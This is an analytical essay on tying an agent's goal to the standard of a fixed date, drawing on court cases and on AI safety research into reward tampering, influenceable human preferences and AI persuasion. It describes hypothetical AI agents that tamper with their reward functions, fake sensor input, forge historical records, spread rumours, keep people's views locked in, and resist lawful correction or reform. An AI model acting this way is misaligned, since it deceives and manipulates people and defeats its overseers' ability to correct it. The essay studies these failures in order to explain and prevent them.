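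Gorsuch, again writing for the majority, assumed for the sake of argument that "sex" in 1964 meant only the biological distinction between male and female. He then tested for causation by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the outcome changed. Suppose an employer has two employees attracted to men, one a man and the other a woman, and fires only the man. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman, so his sex is one of the causes of the firing, which is enough to violate Title VII.

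The employers answered that few people in 1964 would have expected this result. Gorsuch thought that such expectations do not limit a rule whose terms are clear, and he gave examples of early mistakes in applying this one. In 1965 the agency that enforces Title VII considered it helpful for employers to advertise men's and women's jobs separately, but it had reversed its position by the end of the decade. An appeals court allowed a company to turn away mothers of young children while hiring fathers, until the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1971. People can therefore keep a rule fixed and still correct mistakes about what it requires.

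In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito imagined a group of average Americans reading the bill in 1964, and said they would not have dreamed that it protected gay or transgender workers. He cited the norms of the time: psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, every state except Illinois made sodomy a crime, and federal agencies could refuse to employ gay people. Alito denied that he was replacing the text with expectations, and treated the norms as evidence of what readers had understood the text to mean. But asking how imagined readers would have understood the words comes close to holding those readers fixed as the judges.

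Alito also attacked the majority's test on its own terms, by adding a woman and a man who are both attracted to women to the example. An employer who objects to homosexuality fires the man attracted to men and the woman attracted to women, who share a sexual orientation but not a sex. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in the other dissent, argued that a phrase can mean less than its separate words suggest, as "cold war" does not mean any war fought in winter. Kavanaugh thought that "discriminate because of sex" had the same ordinary meaning in 1964 as in 2020, so his disagreement with the majority was about which rule the words expressed.

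Gorsuch's best argument against relying on expectations is that it is unclear whose expectations should count. How many people must have foreseen an application before it counts as expected? Do we include people who had no reason to think about it, or who would have changed their minds after learning new facts or hearing a new argument? The heart surgeon example raises the same difficulty. Alito's partial answer is that we don't need an exact count when nearly everyone would have agreed, and he thought it would have been hard to find a single American in 1964 who read the words as the Court's majority did. His answer doesn't help when past people would have been divided, or when their view would have depended on what someone told them first.

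Gorsuch also argued that relying on expectations is not neutral, because people will often not have expected a law to protect an unpopular group. In a 1998 case, Pennsylvania claimed that Congress had not envisaged applying a disability law to prisoners, and the Supreme Court held that this was irrelevant. Alito's evidence tends to support Gorsuch's argument. If Americans in 1964 would not have read Title VII as protecting gay workers partly because they thought such workers sick or criminal, then a standard that fixes those Americans as judges also preserves their prejudice. Alito agreed that society had been unjust, but thought that Congress should change the law. That reply is reasonable for a statute, which Congress can amend, but an agent's fixed goal can be amended only if the person who set it provides a way to do so.

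People who hope that a fixed rule will come to cover more cases may still be disappointed. In June 2026 the same court considered Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, and upheld state laws that keep transgender girls and women out of female sports teams. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the court looked to the ordinary meaning of "sex" in 1972, found that it could only plausibly mean biological sex, and declined to extend *Bostock*. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Upholds State Restrictions on Transgender Athlete Participation* (2026) reports that the justices were unanimous on Title IX. *Bostock* had assumed the same meaning of "sex", so the different outcome seems to come from the rest of the rule. *Supreme Court allows state laws regulating transgender athletes* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Title IX allows schools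 to have separate women's and men's teams.

### Resisting manipulation and leaving room for correction

If manipulation is the only worry and the goal has to mention esteem or belief, the best thing to fix is the judges as they were when the goal was set, because the agent can't persuade people in the past. But their verdicts include their mistakes, and nobody can correct those without replacing the judges.

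A fixed rule can resist persuasion just as well if it doesn't refer to people's attitudes at the time of judgement. Whoever sets the goal can check the rule for words such as "accepted", "esteemed" and "believed". But a rule without such words may no longer track status in the ordinary sense. If it counted the number of people healed, for example, it could give high status to a physician whom everybody despises. Fixing the rule also prevents people from correcting mistakes in it, although they can still correct a misreading, as they did with the job advertisements.

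Fixing the concept leaves more room for correction than fixing the rule, because people can discover that their old rule captured the concept poorly. It also resists manipulation when the goal is legitimacy in the normative sense, although the agent might still deceive whoever applies the concept. It doesn't when the goal is money, or status in the sense of being esteemed, because the agent can fully achieve the goal by manufacturing acceptance or esteem.

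Fixing the procedure lets later people change the rule, which gives an agent a reason to manipulate them. A fixed rule can create the same incentive if it refers to later decisions, as in the example of the notes and tokens. Suppose that on the specification date money was whatever notes the central bank had issued and not withdrawn. After the lawful reform, the agent's 40 new notes count and its 100 old ones do not. After the manipulation, its 100 old notes count and its 1,000 tokens do not. The totals are 40 and 100, as the investor wanted. This rule succeeds where the one that admitted only the old notes failed, because it refers to the bank's later decisions. But an agent that wants its tokens to count now has to win over the bank's directors instead of the shopkeepers.

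## How fixing the standard removes a reason to manipulate, and where it does not

The case for fixing the standard depends on what an agent stands to gain. The agent's score here means whatever total someone uses to judge how well it has met its goal.

1. The agent can change people's attitudes.
2. It will set out to change them only if it expects this to raise its score.
3. If the goal fixes the standard, people's later attitudes do not enter the score.
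4. So the agent has no reason to change people's attitudes.

On this argument, the investor's agent would not bother to advertise its tokens.

The second premise is about what an agent sets out to do, so it doesn't cover attitudes that change as a by-product of something else. The third premise also leaves a gap, because people who change their minds usually act differently, and their actions can raise or lower the agent's score even if their opinions are no longer part of the standard. The conclusion follows only if later attitudes don't affect the score in this way.

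### How far an agent can move people

Recent experiments have measured how well AI systems can change people's attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with language models. They tested 19 models on 707 issues, instructed each model to argue for a given position, and compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the last of the three experiments, the leading models of the time moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

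Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both behaviour and opinion in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The kinds of conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

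Both studies paid people to take part, and signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than accepting wages in a new currency. Neither study shows that an agent could replace a country's money. But the first premise requires only some influence, and if citizens are evenly divided over, for example, whether to postpone an election, a shift of a few points could decide the outcome.

### Judging the future by the standard at the moment of choice

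Computer scientists have made the argument precise for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward function calculates the reward from the state of the world. The user can often update this function, and a capable agent might find a way to alter it too, by editing the code or by influencing the user's feedback. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) ask when an agent has a reason to alter its reward function.

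Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, and let Θ_t be the standard at that step, meaning the settings of the reward function. R(S_t; Θ_t) is then the reward for that state by that standard. Compare two objectives for an agent that is choosing what to do at step k:

- the usual objective is the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over all later steps t;
- the changed objective is the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over all later steps t.

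An agent with the usual objective can raise its total by improving the state of the world or by changing the standard. With the changed objective, the agent evaluates every future it imagines by Θ_k, the standard at the moment of choice. The action can't affect Θ_k, which comes before it, and the sum no longer includes the later standards that the action could affect. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this remedy in 2007 for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues call it "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. The name is confusing here because the usual objective, not this one, matches the current reading of a goal.

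Dropping the later standards from the sum does not yet show that the agent will leave them alone. The proofs use three assumptions:

- The standard is *private*. It does not affect the world directly, but only through what the agent does.
- The standard is *uninformative*. Someone who knows the state of the world and the agent's action can't predict the next state any better by also knowing the standard.
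- Rewards are *state-based*. The reward for a step depends on the state at that step and on the standard the agent is applying, but not on what the standard has become by then.

The agent takes up a new standard at each step, so its plans can also conflict over time. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into place, then have to clear them away because the user now wants diamonds. An agent can deal with such changes in two ways.

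An agent whose standard may change can plan around the changes or ignore them. If it plans around them, it foresees on Monday that a new standard on Tuesday would set it working towards things that have no value by Monday's standard, so it tries to keep the standard as it is. Under all three assumptions, preserving the standard is the only way this agent could want to influence it. If the agent ignores the changes, it chooses Monday's action as if it would always follow Monday's standard, even though it will follow Tuesday's standard on Tuesday. When the standard is private and rewards are state-based, this agent has no reason to influence the standard, so it won't tamper with it or resist when the user changes it.

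### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gridworld, a simple simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is the total value of the rocks and diamonds there. All diamonds have the same value, as do all rocks, and each value is either +1 or −1. The agent can flip either value by standing on the tile for that value. The user wants diamonds, and if the agent visits the user's tile, diamonds become worth +1 and rocks −1. At the start, the agent is mistakenly rewarded for rocks instead.

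| Agent | What it does about the standard | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual objective | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Standard at the moment of choice, planning around changes | Avoids the user and the value tiles | Rocks |
| Standard at the moment of choice, ignoring changes | Doesn't avoid the user or flip the values | Diamonds |
| Standard of the first step, fixed for good | Has no reason to avoid the user or flip the values | Rocks |

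The first three rows report the paper's results. The last row is an inference about an agent that uses the first standard, Θ_1, at every step. Such an agent has no need to avoid the user, because a correction would not change its goal. For the same reason, it keeps gathering rocks after the user has asked for diamonds.

A frozen goal is like the last row. In the two rows above it, the agent fixes the standard for only one decision and then takes up a new one. Renewing the standard helps when the user is correcting a mistake but does harm when somebody else has tampered with the standard. Suppose a rival gets the town to accept its own tokens overnight. An agent that renews its standard would start collecting the rival's tokens in the morning, although it would never have had a reason to spread them. An agent with a frozen goal would keep collecting the old notes.

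Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about the two middle rows. An agent that protects the standard is better if accidents are the main danger, and one that ignores changes to the standard is better if the user needs to be able to change it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

On the board, the standard is a pair of numbers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the standard is a person's own outlook. At each step of its model, the world is in some state and the person is in some cognitive state, θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how the person evaluates things. The agent's actions can change both states. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can earn a different reward once the person's cognitive state has changed.

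This makes it necessary to say whose evaluation counts:

- Under *real-time reward*, the person evaluates each step as they are at that step.
- Under *initial reward*, the person as they were at the start evaluates every step.

Real-time reward corresponds to the current reading, and initial reward to a frozen reading that fixes the judge.

In the main example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories, and an AI system can either show him some or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a believer, but he goes back to his original outlook if the system stops. The rewards at each step are as follows:

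| Who evaluates the step | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

If the system always leaves Bob alone during an interaction of H steps, its real-time total is 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the original Bob evaluates the first step at −100 and the believer evaluates each of the other H − 1 steps at 100, for a total of 100H − 200. This is more than 10H when H is greater than about 2.2, so converting Bob gives the higher total if there are at least three steps. With three steps, converting him gives 100 and leaving him alone gives 30. With ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100.

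Under initial reward, the original Bob evaluates every step. Leaving him alone earns 10H and showing him conspiracy theories earns −100H. As the argument implies, the system therefore has no reason to convert him, however long the interaction lasts.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a case where the influence can't be justified by saying that the person is glad of it afterwards. The original person gives a reward of 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. The influenced person gives higher rewards for both, but still prefers being left alone, by 25 to 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns a real-time total of 15, while influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximizes the real-time total therefore influences the person against the wishes of both versions, because the influenced version gives higher rewards. Using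 the initial reward removes this incentive as well.

But the protection isn't always welcome. The paper reuses the numbers from Bob's case for Diana, who is lying tired on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge now but will be glad of it once she is full of energy. The trainer keeps nudging her under real-time reward and leaves her on the couch under initial reward. Many readers will want Bob left alone and Diana nudged, but the numbers don't distinguish the two cases, just as the totals for the notes and tokens could not show how the criterion had changed.

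### Lock-in

Initial reward causes trouble when the person's starting outlook is bad. Suppose Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system starts. The system then scores every step by what he wants as a believer, so showing him conspiracy theories always earns 100 and leaving him alone always earns −100. If Bob recovers, the system's best plan is to convert him again, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They add that periodically asking Bob what he wants and updating the standard may not help, because he will ask for more of the same as long as the system keeps him a believer.

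In Bob's case, the system gets its reward for showing him the theories, and he remains a believer as a side effect. In another of their examples, an agent interferes with someone's experience in order to stop them from changing. A person and a robot are cooking together in a video game. The person cares about the score and also enjoys certain jobs, with weight θ on delivering onions and 1 − θ on delivering plates. Doing a job makes them like it more, and each onion they deliver moves θ halfway to 1. Suppose they start with θ = 0, so they enjoy only delivering plates. A single onion would raise θ to ½, and they might then spend more of their time on onions, which are worth nothing extra by the initial standard. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore blocks the person from putting an onion in the pot, and they never find out that they would have enjoyed it.

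Lock-in can also affect a whole society. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has an AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a picture M of its user's values V, and its influence pulls the user towards that picture with strength α. Experience pulls the user towards E, the values that suit present conditions, with strength w. If the picture never updates, and we leave out the influence of friends and chance, the equations imply that the user settles at

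V = (αM + wE) / (α + w).

If the assistant's pull is three times as strong as experience's, the user moves only a quarter of the way from the old values to the suitable ones. If the assistant's picture of the user updates, even slowly, then under the same equations the user eventually gets all the way there, provided that conditions stop changing. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment that adapts to people may be better than fixed alignment.

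Their model assumes that assistants pull people towards an outdated picture, and shows what would follow. It doesn't show that an assistant with a fixed goal would have a reason to do this. The robot in the kitchen does have such a reason, so it is better evidence that a fixed goal can itself reward lock-in.

### The would-be poet

A system that serves a person's original wishes may still change those wishes, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He will never try on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will come to hate being one.

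Becoming a poet and staying one is best by Derek's initial standard, so the assistant encourages him throughout. The assistant has no reason to change his attitude, but the life he originally asked for changes it. Every step is worth −10 by his new standard.

The assistant would act the same way if the figure were −1,000 instead of −10, because Derek's later judgement doesn't enter its total. There is therefore no limit to how badly he can fare by that judgement. The same exclusion protected Bob under initial reward, because the system gained nothing from his later approval.

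Renewing the standard at each step helps a little: the agent still encourages Derek while he is ambitious, but stops once he comes to dislike being a poet. Carroll and colleagues describe this version of initial reward as essentially identical to Everitt's agent that ignores changes.

Another example shows that a fixed standard does not always prevent even deliberate changes of attitude. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. By Charlie's original standard, this raises his reward from −1 to 0, the maximum. By the standard he holds once he is anxious, the same outcome is worth −5. The system frightens Charlie on purpose because his fear gets him to drink the amount that scores best by his original standard. Carroll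 and colleagues admit that the example is rather implausible.

They compare real-time and initial reward with six other objectives, and find that each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their model, concludes that we can't say what a well-aligned system should do without some assumption about which of a person's changing preferences ought to count.

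### When attitudes are part of what the agent works on

None of these papers discusses money, status or legitimacy as social kinds, but the same reasoning applies to all three. It suggests that an agent whose goal is fixed to the original standard can have strong reasons to change people's minds.

Freezing the criterion can create a reason to manipulate. Suppose the investor's agent has a goal that counts only the notes that were money on the specification date. It has 100 of these notes and goods that would sell for another 90, so trading honestly would leave it with 190. If it instead spreads a rumour that the notes will soon be worthless, and their value falls to a tenth of what it was, it can sell its goods for 900 notes and end up with 1,000. Its total stays at 1,000 even if people then stop accepting the notes altogether. On the current reading, those notes would then count for nothing,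 so an agent judged that way would have no reason to destroy people's confidence in them permanently.

If the council's goal fixes the rule that a legitimate government holds elections on time, the council has a reason for lock-in, which here means keeping citizens attached to the old timetable, by propaganda if that works best. Otherwise, citizens may come to favour a delay for their own reasons and press the government to grant one, and the council would then miss its goal. Likewise, if the physician's goal counts the people it heals, the physician can bring in more patients by turning the town against other physicians.

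In all three cases the third premise is true, because nobody's later attitudes help set the standard. The conclusion is still false, because later attitudes affect what the standard measures. The agent can use people's attitudes the same way it uses prices or roads.

Goals about social kinds also strain each of the three assumptions in the proofs:

- *Private.* The numbers on the board can't push a rock. But a town's respect for healers helps to decide who trains as a physician and whom the town pays, so the standard affects the world without any help from the agent.
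- *Uninformative.* Anyone who knows what people accept as money can better predict what they will do with a pile of notes.
- *State-based.* If high status simply is being esteemed, the reward at each date depends on people's attitudes at that date. We could count those attitudes as part of the state of the world, which would satisfy the assumption as it is worded. But the agent would then earn its reward by changing that part of the state.

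Everitt and colleagues recognise that their assumptions often fail in practice. For instance, if others can see an agent's standard, the agent might change that standard to convince them that it will cooperate.

A failed assumption does not prove that the agent will manipulate anybody. The proofs rely on diagrams of what can cause what, which can establish that an agent has no reason to influence something but not that it has one. We then have to examine the particular goal and work out what the agent could gain, as with the rumour about the notes.

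### Before the specification date

The argument also covers only what an agent does after the specification date. Suppose the investor announces in November that the standard will be whatever counts as money on 1 January. The agent then has several weeks to get its tokens into use in shops. If it succeeds by New Year's Day, the tokens will permanently count as money under the frozen standard, even if the public later realises what happened and refuses to take them. The freeze preserves the result of the manipulation, as it did when Bob was already a believer at the start.

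A fixed standard can also preserve the effects of earlier manipulation by someone other than the agent. A ruler may have spent years persuading citizens that critics belong in prison before the founders' council begins its work. If the goal fixes those citizens as the judges, the standard will include what the ruler taught them.

A goal that resets its standard every January gives the agent a new chance each year to change the standard by influencing people beforehand. The agent has a reason to do this only if it plans past the end of December, because otherwise the next standard doesn't affect its score.

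One precaution is to choose a date before the agent existed, or at least before anyone knew that the date would matter. The agent can't have prepared for that date, although other people may have influenced attitudes for their own reasons. But choosing an earlier date also ties the goal to older attitudes.

### The record of what people thought

Once the goal is set, the agent can't change what people thought at that time, but it may be able to change what others believe they thought. Someone who judges the agent in 2040 by the standard of 2030 has to rely on laws, surveys, newspapers and memories. An agent that forges a survey from 2030 can raise its score without changing what anyone now thinks about money or status.

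Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the information that goes into the standard as a separate problem from tampering with the standard itself. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a fault in its satellite navigation that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. In another version of their rocks and diamonds example, the agent is rewarded for the diamonds it can see in the goal area. It can see only four squares at a time, and it can add fake diamonds to its view, as if it were taping pictures to its camera lens. The plan with the highest reward is to cover all four squares with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

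One solution, from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens knows there is no diamond behind the picture. Similarly, an agent whose score depended on its belief about the attitudes of 2030 would gain nothing by forging a survey, since it would know the survey was forged. The solution works only if the agent's beliefs are interpreted correctly when the reward is calculated. Otherwise, the agent may get a high reward by having beliefs that are misinterpreted. The solution also doesn't help an investor who can't access the agent's beliefs and has to rely on the archive.

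Another of their designs treats the right standard as an unknown fact and has the agent look for evidence about it. That suits a frozen goal, whose standard is a fact about the past. Under suitable versions of the three assumptions, such an agent could want only for the evidence to be more informative, so it would have a reason to preserve the archive instead of forging it.

This agent might still interrogate people by force to find out more about the standard. It could also reach the wrong answer and stick to it. The agent never observes the true standard, so it can't learn from experience how well the evidence reflects it. The designer has to specify that in advance. If the designer assumes that people answered old surveys honestly when they didn't, the agent will adopt the errors in their answers. It may then dismiss a townsperson who remembers 2030 and tries to correct it.

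## The cost when institutions change lawfully

A fixed goal does not adjust to any later change in what counts as money, status or legitimacy, whether a swindler or a parliament made the change. When the change is a proper reform, the agent may pursue something that no longer serves its original function. The agent may also misclassify new cases or have a reason to oppose the reform.

Suppose that, after the lawful reform that left the agent with 100 old notes and 40 new ones, the central bank will swap old notes for new ones, one for one, until the end of the year. The agent won't swap its old notes, because that would cut its frozen total from 100 to 0. Once the deadline has passed and people will give ten old notes for one new one, the agent can trade its 40 new notes for 400 old ones. Its frozen total is then 500, and the investor has no money.

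Suppose the founders fixed the rule that a government is legitimate only if citizens elect it by ballots cast in person. Ten years later, after a long public debate, the legislature lets people vote by post. Elections still do what the founders wanted, and the founders would probably not have minded the change. But the council has to class the next government as illegitimate because some of its votes were cast by post.

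The council already had a reason to keep citizens attached to the old election timetable, which is lock-in. It can also obstruct a lawful reform without trying to change anyone's opinion. If the fixed rule requires an election every four years and citizens propose a constitutional amendment to make it every five, the council has a reason to lobby legislators against the amendment or delay it in court.

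An agent with a frozen goal won't oppose every reform. The investor's agent might welcome a new currency, because the change would make the old notes cheap to collect. But it would have a reason to resist the change if the bank shredded old notes so quickly that few were left to buy.

### Hart's rules of change

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to doubt that the frozen reading is faithful even to the institution that existed when the goal was set.

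In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined a small community that has only primary rules, which impose duties, such as rules against violence and theft. The community has no authoritative way to find out what its rules are or to settle whether someone has broken one. Nobody can deliberately change the rules either. They change only slowly, as something people used to do by choice becomes compulsory or as people stop enforcing an old duty. Hart thought that legal systems remedy this with *rules of change*, which give some person or body the power to introduce new rules and abolish old ones, often by a set procedure.

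An institution's rules include its rules for changing them. Suppose a chess club's rules on 1 January set an entry fee of £5 and let members amend any rule at the annual meeting. At that meeting in March, the members raise the fee to £6. Someone who keeps paying £5 and claims to be following the January rules is mistaken, because those rules also required everyone to accept the result of the meeting.

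The same is true of money wherever a legislature controls the currency. On the day the goal was set, parliament's power to revise the list of valid notes was in force along with the list itself. An investor who fixes the goal to that day's list drops this power, so fidelity to the old institution can't justify the choice, though there may be other good reasons for it.

The argument applies only where rules of change exist. A town can vote to create a medal for nurses, but it cannot make people admire nurses by voting. Like Hart's static community, informal status has no rules of change, and neither does money that arose without any authority, such as cigarettes.

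Hart also pointed out that private people exercise a small version of the legislature's power when they make contracts and wills, because they create new duties. They can use this power to tie someone's duties to an earlier standard. If the standard then changes, a court may have to decide what the old words require.

### A dollar of 1930

Many American bonds once had a gold clause, which protected lenders against a cut in the dollar's gold content. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1935), a creditor sued over a $1,000 railroad bond dated 1 February 1930 and due thirty years later. The railroad had promised to pay principal and interest in gold coin that matched the "standard of weight and fineness" of that date, so the clause in effect named a specification date. The Court treated the clause as a promise to pay an amount of money measured by the 1930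 gold dollar, not as a contract to deliver metal.

During the banking crisis of 1933, the government stopped paying out gold and ordered people to exchange their gold coin for other currency. On 5 June, Congress declared gold clauses contrary to public policy and allowed debtors to pay any debt dollar for dollar in ordinary legal tender. On 31 January 1934, the president reduced the weight of the gold dollar. The creditor's $22.50 coupon for six months' interest fell due the next day.

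The new price of gold follows from the weights, since a troy ounce is 480 grains and the coins were nine-tenths gold:

| | Old gold dollar | New gold dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of coin metal | 25.8 grains | 15 5/21 grains |
| Pure gold | 23.22 grains | 13.71 grains |
| Price of an ounce of pure gold | $20.67 | $35.00 |

With an enforceable gold clause, a creditor could claim 35.00 / 20.67, or about $1.69, in new money for each dollar of debt, so the coupon would be worth $38.10. Without the clause, the creditor received one new dollar for each dollar of debt, and that dollar represented only 59% as much gold.

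The Court held, by five votes to four, that the railroad owed $22.50. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that people cannot put their dealings beyond the reach of Congress by making contracts about them. He said that contracts on a subject Congress controls have a "congenital infirmity". One precedent he cited concerned an 1871 contract in which a railroad gave free travel in return for the release of a claim for damages. The contract was lawful when it was made, but the parties could not enforce it after Congress passed a new railway law in 1906. In Hart's terms, the power to make contracts is subordinate to the power to make laws.

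Hughes also had to show that the clauses interfered with the reform. Estimates before the Court put the debt containing them at $75 billion or more. Cities, railroads and utilities now collected taxes, fares and charges in new dollars, but under the clauses they would have had to pay $1.69 for each dollar they owed. That would have added about $52 billion to what debtors owed in total. A House committee had remarked that gold clauses in a few contracts would hardly matter, but nearly every American bond contained one. Frozen goals may be similar, in that one agent that insists on old notes is a nuisance to its owner, while a million of them could obstruct a currency reform.

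### The debtor that changed the standard

The creditors had a good case too. They had foreseen this risk and bargained for protection against it. The bondholder's lawyer asked whether Congress, because it also controls weights and measures, could let someone who owes a bushel of wheat deliver half a bushel. McReynolds, dissenting for all four justices in the minority in *Gold Clause Cases*, warned of "confiscation of property rights and repudiation of national obligations".

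The national obligations were the government's own bonds. When the Court heard the cases, the government still owed about $12 billion on bonds with gold clauses, and paying $1.69 on the dollar would have cost it roughly $8 billion extra. The government therefore stood to gain from changing the standard, which is what lenders who ask for a gold clause worry about.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. United States* (1935), the holder of a $10,000 war bond from 1918 demanded $16,931.25. This time Hughes agreed with the creditor about the principle. He argued that if Congress could rewrite its promises whenever they became inconvenient, the nation's pledge of its credit would be illusory. In a footnote, he cited Alexander Hamilton's view that a government that makes a contract acts as a "moral agent" rather than a legislator.

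But the bondholder got only $10,000. Hughes reasoned that the bondholder could not have exported gold coin or sold it freely at home without a licence, and that all American dollars now had the same value in domestic payments. The bondholder had shown no loss of buying power, so the extra $6,931.25 would be an "unjustified enrichment". Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result, but saw no benefit to the bondholder in being told he had an inviolable right and no remedy.

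Hughes thought the clause was meant to protect against loss, and he measured loss by what the money could buy. Prices had fallen steeply in the Depression, so creditors who got back the face value could often buy more with it than when they made the loan. An agent whose goal was fixed to the gold dollar of 1918 would have put the debt at $16,931.25, because its score would not take the clause's purpose into account.

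### What counted as commerce on the San Juan River

The bonds specified a date, but the negotiators of the 1858 boundary treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua did not say which year's meanings to use. The treaty gave Nicaragua the San Juan River and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), Nicaragua began restricting Costa Rican boats in the 1980s and charging their passengers fees in the mid-1990s. Costa Rica sued in 2005.

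In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice first used grammar to choose between two translations of a treaty phrase. Nicaragua translated it as "with articles of trade" and Costa Rica as "for the purposes of commerce". The words that follow, "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", make sense after "commerce" but not after "articles of trade", so the Court chose Costa Rica's translation.

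The countries also disagreed about what "comercio" covers. Nicaragua in effect argued for a frozen reading. It admitted that boats were already carrying passengers on the river at a good profit in 1858, but said that people then used "commerce" only for trade in goods, and that only this original meaning matched what the drafters intended. Costa Rica relied on nineteenth-century dictionaries, which also defined the word as dealings between peoples. That meaning would cover even public officials who travel by river to provide health care and schooling. The Court rejected this reading because it would have covered nearly every boat on the river, leaving the words "for the purposes of commerce" with almost no effect.

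The Court agreed with Nicaragua that the parties' intention in 1858 was decisive, but pointed out that they could have intended a word's meaning to change over time. It held that courts should generally presume this when the word is generic and the treaty is meant to last for a very long time or indefinitely. "Commerce" names a whole class of activity, and the right of navigation was perpetual, so the present meaning applied. Costa Rican boats could therefore carry tourists as long as the operator charged more than a token price. The right generally did not cover police boats.

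Some old terms still keep their original meanings. The Court cited its own earlier decisions that had kept to them, including one on the phrase "centre of the main channel" in an 1890 agreement between Britain and Germany. People who use a river channel to mark a border presumably want the border to stay in the same place.

The judgment also goes further than Justice Gorsuch did in the case about railway workers' pay. He kept the meaning of "money" fixed and allowed new things to fall under it, while the International Court of Justice was prepared to apply the present meaning of "commerce" even if that meaning had changed. The court also let Nicaragua's powers change over time, accepting that Nicaragua could regulate boats to protect the environment, an aim nobody would have anticipated in 1858.

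Judge Skotnikov (2009), in *Navigational and Related Rights*, reached the same result by different reasoning. He thought both countries had probably understood "comercio" in 1858 to mean trade in goods, as other commercial treaties of the period did, and that the Court should have looked at how the two countries had behaved since. His approach protects each side more, because a new meaning needs support from the conduct of both.

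The Court's presumption let Costa Rica benefit from a change in the meaning of "commerce" and somewhat reduced Nicaragua's control of its own river. Neither government could decide by itself what people call commerce, but the investor's agent can cause its tokens to become money in the ordinary sense. Because "money" is a generic term and the agent's goal has no end date, the same presumption would let the tokens count as soon as that happened.

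### A bequest to end slavery

Governments can renegotiate a treaty, but a donor who leaves money in a will cannot be consulted after death. If a charitable gift can no longer serve its stated purpose, a court may direct the money to a similar purpose under the doctrine of cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

A Massachusetts court decided *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* in 1867. The donor had left one sum to turn public opinion against slavery through books, newspapers and speeches, and another to help fugitive slaves from the slaveholding states. After his death, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Abolition was also a moral advance, but the trustees' difficulty was that a lawful amendment had left their instructions with nothing to apply to.

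The court ordered the trustees to use the gift as closely as possible to the way the donor had wanted. *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869) records that the new purposes included educating and supporting freed slaves, and that money went to a society that ran schools for them. The trustees then disagreed about how to spend the gift. Two of the nine had declined to serve, and four of the remaining seven wanted the schools to get no more than $5,000. The judges unanimously held that the society had to spend what it received on the schools.

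Without a court, following the instructions literally could have done much more harm than leaving trustees idle. An agent scored on the number of fugitive slaves it helped could not have raised its score after slavery ended. It would have had a reason to oppose the Thirteenth Amendment, even though the amendment would have delighted the donor.

The strict threshold for cy-près protects donors. In 1855 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quoted the jurist Joseph Story's remark that judges had once pushed the doctrine to extravagant lengths. By Story's time, a court would depart from the donor's instructions only as far as they couldn't be carried out literally. Trustees couldn't redirect the money just because they had thought of a better use for it. If they could, people would have less reason to leave money to charity, and trustees could use reform as an excuse to fund their own projects.

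### Jefferson and Madison

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", which means that each generation may use it and take its produce but can't burden the next with debts. He thought the same principle applied to laws, so he wanted a limit on how long one generation could bind another.

Jefferson concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should lapse after 19 years. He calculated this limit from the French naturalist Buffon's table of ages at death. In a steady population with 23,994 births a year, 348,417 people would be over 21 at any moment. Half of them would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would be dead.

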